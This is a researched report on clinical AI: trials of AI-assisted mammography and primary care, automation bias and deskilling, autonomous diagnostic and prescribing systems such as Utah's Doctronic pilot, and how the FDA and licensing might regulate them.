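MASAI tested less human reading, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial also changed several things at once, since radiologists in the AI group had risk scores and marks as well as fewer colleagues checking their work.

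Lång and colleagues hoped to make use of automation bias. They expected that knowing a mammogram's risk would make radiologists less likely to recall women at low risk and less likely to miss cancers in women at high risk. They saw no harmful effect, but warned that radiologists might rely too much on the software over time.

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large, but it did not assign women at random (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed her the area and prompted her to reconsider. She saw this alert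 only after giving her own opinion.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. This agrees with MASAI, but the gap in detection was much smaller before adjustment, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom feature. This left more cancers in the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. The result held up in several further checks, but some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

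### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and AI software checks for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. They are not physicians, so the World Medical Association's rule would require a physician to review the AI's advice before they used it. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people.

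The tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that she can ignore. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. In the main phase, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer visit with such an error for every 14 visits.

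#### What coaching changed

The tool had much less effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the AI's last assessment was still red. The software also ran unseen for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, which suggests that clinicians with access often did not see the alerts or did not act on them.

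Penda then began to coach its staff. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and managers told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against others. The share of visits left in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7%.

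Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because engineers also sped up the tool during the first month and fixed alerts that had not appeared reliably. Nor did coaching work for everyone. The clinicians who left the most visits in red were slipping back by the end. Still, the study shows that a hospital cannot judge such software without considering how it trains and manages the people who use it.

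Ranking clinicians by how often their decisions agree with the AI could also discourage justified overrides. Penda's managers had first checked the red alerts and found them generally sound, but a hospital that skipped this step could create automation bias among its staff.

#### Better notes, similar outcomes

Patients did about equally well in both groups. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

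The later trial that Ranji cites, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assessed patient outcomes more carefully. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and an expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

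Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI. Better plans may not have changed outcomes much within two weeks because most of these patients would have recovered anyway. Penda was also auditing its clinicians' work already, so the tool had less to improve than it might elsewhere. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, whereas managers in the earlier study did.

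Neither study could rule out rare harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the AI. But a tool that harms none of 4,693 patients could still have a true harm rate as high as about one in 1,600. At that rate, it would harm about 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need an estimated 100,000 patients or more to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

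### When the AI is switched off

Clinicians at Penda seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which its first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among those who could not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, but some of the drop may have come from clinicians learning to write notes that the software would not rate red. The clinicians also still had the tool when Penda measured them, so the results could not reveal deskilling, which would show only when they had to work without it.

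Budzyń and colleagues made that comparison in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. Sánchez gives the same rates.

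A fall of about a fifth is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers compared two periods, and other things besides the AI may have changed between them. The centers did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

The study's results with the AI switched on make deskilling a less complete explanation. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered both rates, as could doctors looking less carefully and leaving more of the search to the software.

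Three months is also a short time to forget a skill that these doctors had each practised on more than 2,000 patients. A lapse in attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, and would probably be easier to reverse. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, advises caution about the finding but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

A prospective Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, examines the same question but measures the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. This is not an exact replication, because not every polyp is an adenoma and some adenomas are smaller than that. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI, then have all of them work unaided on similar patients.

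### How reviewers respond at volume

Some of these studies also recorded what clinicians did with the AI's individual outputs. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) did the same for an earlier version of AI Consult that clinicians had to open themselves. Physicians examined 1,469 consultations from 2024 and judged that the AI had given potentially harmful advice in 115.

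| AI output | Number | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI: mammogram flagged as extra high risk | 490 | Recalled 189 women, did not recall 301 (61%) |
| PRAIM: safety-net alert | 2,233 | Accepted 1,077, rejected 1,156 (52%) |
| PRAIM: mammogram tagged as normal | 154,891 | Sent 8,032 (5%) to a meeting of radiologists for discussion |
| AI Consult, 2025 trial: red alert | 1,000 | Followed 195 fully and 573 partly, did not follow 232 (23%) |
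| AI Consult, 2024: potentially harmful advice | 115 | Adopted 25 fully and 42 partly, did not act on 48 (42%) |

The radiologists judged the software's flags for themselves. In MASAI, they rejected most of the flags in the extra-high-risk group, even though they had instructions to recall every woman in that group unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. Of the 189 women they recalled, 136 had cancer. In PRAIM, the alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

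But some of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to tell whether the rejections were sound decisions or missed chances to find cancer early.

In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel rated 918 of the 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 232 of the 1,000. Even if those 232 included all 82 alerts that the panel did not rate this way, at least 150 of the rejections were false overrides. That is at least 16% of the good alerts, which is within the range from the laboratory experiments. Clinicians therefore wrongly rejected more alerts than the 82 that could have been bad.

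The clinicians may have had better reasons than the panel could see, because they had the patient in front of them and the panel worked from written records. Some of Penda's staff complained that the tool recommended drugs they didn't have, or that it advised against an injection even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. But the panel considered 72% of the responses to red alerts unjustified, and missing details are unlikely to explain all of those judgments.

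Clinicians were not much better at resisting bad advice. In the 2024 records, potentially harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases, although clinicians made no AI-prompted change in 62% of consultations. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

#### What incident reports leave out

Those 67 cases, found in an audit, are the clearest field record of clinicians approving wrong outputs. Incident reports are much more reassuring. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the ten weeks of the later Penda study, and the AI's advice had not created a new danger in any of them. Differences between the two versions of the tool may explain part of the contrast. But staff usually file a report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed, so a bad recommendation that a clinician approves without visible consequences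 goes unreported.

The 12 reports give more detail about warnings that had no effect. In one, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI issued several red alerts calling for oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not yet appear reliably. In three others, the AI did not suggest a safer course and the clinician's mistake went uncorrected. One of these mistakes was prescribing a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Clinicians who have come to expect warnings may assume that a decision is safe when none appears.

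#### Sixteen seconds

PRAIM also recorded how long radiologists spent on each mammogram when they used the AI viewer. The median was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds for untagged ones, and 99 seconds for those the safety net covered.

Sixteen seconds may be a sensible amount of time to spend on a mammogram that almost certainly shows no cancer, even if it sounds like a formality. The radiologists spent six times as long on mammograms where the software's result differed from theirs or indicated a high risk. Spending 16 seconds on every mammogram would be more worrying, since it would suggest that they gave hard cases no more thought than easy ones.

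The tag may still have made radiologists less careful. Those using the AI viewer found one cancer for every 7,700 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, compared with one for every 4,300 when neither radiologist used the viewer. Automation bias could produce this pattern, but the numbers are small (20 cancers and 25), and the two groups of women were not strictly comparable. Both groups of radiologists also sent about 5% of these mammograms for discussion. Those using the viewer would probably have sent fewer if the tag had simply made them stop paying attention.

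Time spent and override rates are therefore not enough to distinguish real review from nominal review. A hospital also needs to know whether reviewers reject wrong outputs more often than right ones, so someone must establish the correct answer afterwards for a sample of both. Penda's expert panel did this for red alerts. In screening, interval cancers eventually provide much of the answer.

### What the reader adds to the AI

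None of the randomised trials above had a group in which AI acted alone, but the screening studies recorded enough to estimate part of what the radiologists contributed. In PRAIM, radiologists with the AI viewer recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. Many people would accept that many recalls to find one cancer, since a recall usually means some anxious days and more tests, while a missed cancer can kill. The radiologists also had to read about 155,000 mammograms to find those 20 cancers, and they might have saved more lives by spending that time on other work.

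Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have fallen by 15% instead of 2.5%.

The MASAI trial supports the same conclusion. In its interim analysis, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. If the software had cleared all these women by itself, screening in the AI group would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, still more than the 203 found under standard reading. Radiologists would also have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining work. These calculations cannot include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, and they assume that nothing else about screening would change.

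Radiologists sometimes act on information that is not in the image. Of the 440 women recalled from the single-reader group in MASAI, 114 had reported symptoms, such as a lump. An AI given only the mammograms would have missed these symptoms. However, a clinic could send every woman with symptoms to a doctor without requiring a doctor to read all the other mammograms.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer to a direct test, because its radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's assessment. AuntMinnie reported in 2023 that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. But mammograms that the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. So under "AI alone", the software chose which mammograms people would discuss, and people still had a say before a woman was recalled.

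This comparison is harder to make in primary care, because the AI depends on someone else to gather the facts. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Kenyan clinical officer, Njeri, who heard through her stethoscope the whoosh of a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist later confirmed. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day, though the software could not have heard the sound itself.

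## Medical AI that acts without a doctor, and how it might be licensed

In April 2018, the FDA authorized software that examines the eyes of people with diabetes and decides whether they need a specialist, without a doctor looking at the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency authorized in any field of medicine. The World Medical Association wants a physician to review every AI output, but regulators have already allowed systems that work without this review.

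### An eye test with two answers

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Early treatment can prevent much of the harm, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, lets patients be tested at an ordinary family practice. A staff member photographs the retinas, and the software either detects more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye care professional, or recommends repeating the test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

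*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the FDA's decision. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took more detailed images, which a specialist center in Wisconsin graded to establish the correct answers. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%.

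In ordinary use, the 25 people the software missed would have been told to wait a year. Most of them were probably in little immediate danger, because the software caught 37 of the 38 people whose retinopathy threatened their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which eye doctors detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The comparison is rough because those doctors examined different patients. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes the software. But without this test, many people with diabetes would not have their eyes examined.

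The FDA limited the software to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software checks only for retinopathy. In the trial, it gave negative results to six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. An eye specialist might have noticed these, so a negative result does not mean that a patient's eyes are healthy.

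Later studies had mixed results. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% of them received a result, because staff could not photograph the others' eyes or the software rejected the images. Staff were not allowed to use eye drops to widen the pupils or to retake rejected images, whereas the American trial allowed both. Among patients with a result, the software rated the disease as more severe than an eye doctor did in 41.0% of cases and as less severe in 4.8%. Overrating severity is safer than underrating it, but it can send people to specialists unnecessarily. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that in a Dutch study, the software's sensitivity was 91% by one grading standard and 68% by another.

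The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts contractual liability for the software's performance. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional, and cites the company's own figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the system. In the AMA's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Abràmoff argues that a family doctor who uses the software has outsourced the eye examination and should not be liable for it. His argument is easier to accept for a system that gives a complete answer to one question, where the family doctor has no part in reading the images, than for one that offers advice.

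### X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, a Class IIb device that writes the report on a chest X-ray by itself if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. It leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit said that ChestLink had made no clinically relevant errors in pilot programs. Hospitals are supposed to first run it on their old images, then use it under supervision, before they let it report alone.

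In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Chest specialists judged 1,100 X-rays abnormal, and the software correctly withheld 1,090 of these (99%) from automatic reporting. The hospitals' original reports identified about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who may leave out minor or long-standing findings that don't matter to the patient's care.

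ChestLink achieved this by using a very cautious threshold for clearing X-rays. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have spared radiologists about 8% of their reading. The share would be higher in a clinic where most patients are healthy. A hospital could lower the threshold to save more work, but the software would then miss more disease.

In 2020, before ChestLink was certified, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous imaging AI without more rigorous testing and monitoring. The Danish study does not fully answer this concern, because it tested the software on old images and did not follow patients whose X-rays nobody had read. European certification covers only device law, so a hospital might still need the patient's explicit consent under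 the EU's data protection rules if clearing an X-ray counts as a significant automated decision.

### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

LumineticsCore and ChestLink each analyze an image. Doctronic's chatbot in Utah goes further by issuing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the program started in January.

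The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed even though it is titled a draft. The licensing division relaxes several telehealth rules and promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also won't discipline a licensed provider whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, so a prescription can carry the name of a clinician who has had no contact with the patient. Harmed patients keep all their usual legal remedies against the company.

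To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. It then asks whether the drug is working and whether she has side effects, allergies or new illnesses, or takes other medicines. If her answers fit the guidelines, the AI can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI. If the answers are complicated or contradictory, it passes the case to a doctor. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

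The agreement reduces the doctor's role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The AI becomes autonomous in the second phase, since a patient could collect her pills before any doctor has reviewed the renewal.

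The state lists about 190 eligible drugs and says it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The original list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors normally monitor with blood tests; flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones; and apixaban, which can cause severe bleeding.

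Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance that covered its AI. But in its terms of service, the company told patients that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for prescription renewals in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6. The state was right to object, because malpractice insurance does little for a patient who has signed away most of her claim.

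Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts believe the chatbot now falls under the FDA's authority, but the agency has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

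### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program immediately. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told Perrone that the state's message was essentially "no, you don't have a say in it". The board also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works, and that without this review patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

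The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the program before it started, and that the board's role was advisory. It also pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but a poor defense of the later ones, because the program is meant to find out whether the doctor's approval is necessary.

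The state made a stronger case in its May memorandum, which compared Doctronic with how refills usually work. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and spends little time on each. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum also cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, although nobody knows how many of these a refill chatbot could prevent. More than a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

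But a doctor in the patient's usual practice can open her medical record, while Doctronic mainly has access to pharmacy dispensing records. It may therefore miss that her kidneys are failing or that a hospital stopped the drug last week. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI cannot. The state conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the program treats.

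The state considered requiring access to a patient's record or a free video visit before any renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic must offer these options but may go ahead if the patient declines and gives a reason. The stricter rule would shut out some of the people with no regular doctor, who stand to gain the most. The state also proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs from the eligible list, and adding visits and blood tests for some others. For apixaban, it wanted current laboratory results on file before each release. This precaution is sensible, but it means that some of the eligible drugs did need monitoring.

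### What Utah has learned, and what it has added

The early results look reassuring but provide little information about autonomous AI. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the chatbot found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the chatbot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

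All of these renewals went through a doctor, and doctors were still reviewing every order in July, so the safety record up to then is for a system with a human in the loop. The agreement also relies on how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't require them to decide before they see the AI's answer. Even if they usually agree, that would not by itself show that the AI is accurate.

Doctronic's evidence from before the program has a similar weakness. According to Deseret News (2026), the company says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study, co-written by both of Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a drug someone has taken for years is no longer safe.

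Utah has nonetheless expanded the experiment. In the spring, it signed an agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry company. In October, it added three programs, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which should help because its early information about Doctronic came mostly from the company. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

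The acne program is the biggest step because Nolla Health's AI will write first prescriptions, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). When Doctronic renews a drug, a clinician has already examined the patient's problem and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken it without serious harm. Nolla's AI has neither safeguard. But acne is rarely dangerous, so a wrong diagnosis will usually do less harm than a wrong decision about a heart drug.

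### The FDA's two questions

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices suggests judging the risk of each function by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The harm ranges from limited to severe.

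Medical AI can be risky whether it acts on its own or only gives advice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Software that autonomously prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, which could cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is also risky, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make that advice less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients should get a higher risk rating, because patients may be less able than clinicians to spot an error.

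The FDA's approach to testing borrows from the way medicine assesses clinicians. A developer would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on standard cases. These tests could check whether the product recognizes an emergency, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and gives the same answer when a patient rephrases the question. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, and so would sending too few people.

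The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the software on past patients' data, or in a working clinic with the outputs hidden from staff. It could also use actors who play patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective clinical study, though the FDA would not always require one. For questions with no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel or "a median clinician in practice". A system could match the median clinician and still be worse than nearly half of all doctors, which might be good enough for someone with no doctor but not for a patient who has a good one.

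The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product before its release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated tests, clinicians' review of a sample of outputs, and checks for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favors this trade, partly because studies before release can bankrupt a company. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, but it is right that a study of one version provides little evidence about the next, especially when an outside supplier can change the underlying model. The disadvantage is that the first patients bear more of the risk. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar trades before and been reluctant to make them.

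None of this is policy yet, and formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency took comments on it until October 19. The paper does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper also leaves open which functions count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require.

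The paper is hard to reconcile with the agency's position on Utah. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function, the highest level of activity in this framework. Yet the FDA has let Utah test a chatbot meant to prescribe medication autonomously.

### UpDoc and the locked dose

The FDA took a more cautious route with UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes that it cleared in December 2025. A clinician chooses the patient's insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports her readings by voice or text, and the app tells her how much insulin to take. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains.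 The same readings therefore always produce the same dose, which a language model would not guarantee.

UpDoc shows that a doctor can supervise an AI closely without approving each output, because she sets the dosing rule for each patient in advance. In Doctronic's later phases, the AI instead applies general guidelines to patients whom the supervising doctors may never have met. UpDoc is still vulnerable to errors in its conversation with the patient. If the language model recorded "one hundred and eighteen" as "one hundred and eighty", the algorithm would use the wrong number to calculate the dose, even if the algorithm itself worked correctly.

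The FDA cleared the app because it was similar enough to an insulin-dosing product already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists no clinical studies, only software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. It does not mention a language model. McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc calls its app the first cleared device with patient-facing language models, but MedTech Dive wrote in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The summary's omission of a language model may explain the difference. It also makes the clearance a weak precedent for a language model that makes the medical decision itself.

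### Should software need a license?

Under device law, regulators assess whether a product is safe for its intended use. Under a licensing system, they would instead assess whether the AI is competent to practise, and could limit or withdraw its permission to do so. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensure framework for clinical AI in *JAMA* in May 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will outperform doctors using AI, so their joint proposal suggests that people on both sides of that debate can support licensure. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper cites their framework and adapts to device law the idea of assessing AI the way clinicians are assessed.

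Licensing for medical AI could be modeled on a doctor's career. A doctor passes examinations, treats patients under supervision, and gains independence as she shows that she can be trusted. Later she has to keep her knowledge current, and a board can restrict or revoke her license. Software could similarly take standard tests, work for a period with doctors approving its decisions, receive a license for certain tasks, and be reassessed regularly. Utah's three phases already resemble a short residency. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state has in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

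Licensing suits general-purpose AI better than device law does, because nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask. Medical boards can't test a new doctor on every disease either, so they judge from a sample of cases whether she can handle the rest.

That inference is also the proposal's weakest point. A person who passes a medical examination almost always understands simpler things the examination does not test, such as that a man cannot be pregnant. Software can pass a hard test and fail an easy one, or do well because the test questions were in its training data. The FDA's paper acknowledges that public tests have this last problem. Testing on new cases and a long supervised period would help, but a license for software would need much more evidence than a doctor's examination results.

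Licensing also assumes that the license holder stays the same. Doctors change slowly, but a software company can replace its model overnight, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new examination. The FDA faces the same question with devices. A program could also repeat a dangerous error in every clinic that uses it, while a doctor who makes the same error harms only her own patients. However, the company could correct the error everywhere at once, which no medical board can do with doctors.

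The threat of losing a medical license gives doctors a reason to be careful, but it can't deter software. The Cicero Institute's model bill addresses this by licensing the company, which does respond to the loss of income. Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. If each state wrote its own examination, developers might apply first in the state with the easiest one. A national license would avoid this, but states have traditionally licensed medical practitioners, while the FDA regulates products.

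Licensing software only for certain tasks, such as renewing blood-pressure prescriptions, would address part of the AMA's objection to licensing it as a physician, because the software would not have to be called a doctor.

### Where their errors would appear

Regulators have limited these systems to narrow tasks. LumineticsCore, ChestLink and Doctronic also pass doubtful cases to people, so the errors that matter most are in cases the software doesn't flag as doubtful, such as a false negative on an eye test, an abnormal X-ray reported as normal, or a prescription renewal that should have gone to a doctor. No clinician sees these errors at the time. A tumor missed on an X-ray may be discovered a year later, and the patient may never learn that software had cleared the image. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety.

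Utah's reviews will find only fairly common errors. If doctors saw no serious error in the first 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. Suppose the AI renewed 5,000 prescriptions a month in the final phase and made a serious error in one of every 1,000. That would be five serious errors a month, but doctors who checked a random 5% to 10% of renewals would find one only every two to four months. They could find more by focusing on riskier drugs, or by checking which patients later went to hospital.

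Safety also depends on more than accuracy. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence on AI for diabetic eye disease comes from studies of diagnostic accuracy, not from trials that measured patient outcomes. Even when the AI's result is correct, patients can still lose their sight if they don't return for their next test or can't get an appointment after a referral.

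Utah is well placed to run the comparison that other studies lack. Once the state is willing to let the AI act alone, it could randomly assign renewal requests to the AI alone or to the AI with a doctor's approval, and compare patients' hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses. This would directly measure what the doctor's approval adds, though the trial would need many thousands of patients to detect rare harms.

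## Who is liable when a doctor follows or rejects AI

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must usually prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the patient harm as a result. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. A doctor who prescribed penicillin to a man with an infection, despite an allergy in his record, would almost certainly fall below it. But the man would have no claim if he never reacted to the drug. If he would have died of his infection under any treatment, the doctor's mistake did not cause his death. An AI's advice has no special status in such a case and matters mainly as evidence of what a competent doctor would have known or done.

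### Eight combinations of advice and response

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor who uses AI by varying whether the AI's advice matches ordinary practice, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The table gives the likely legal result of each combination, assuming that one of the doctor's two choices, following or rejecting the advice, would harm the patient.

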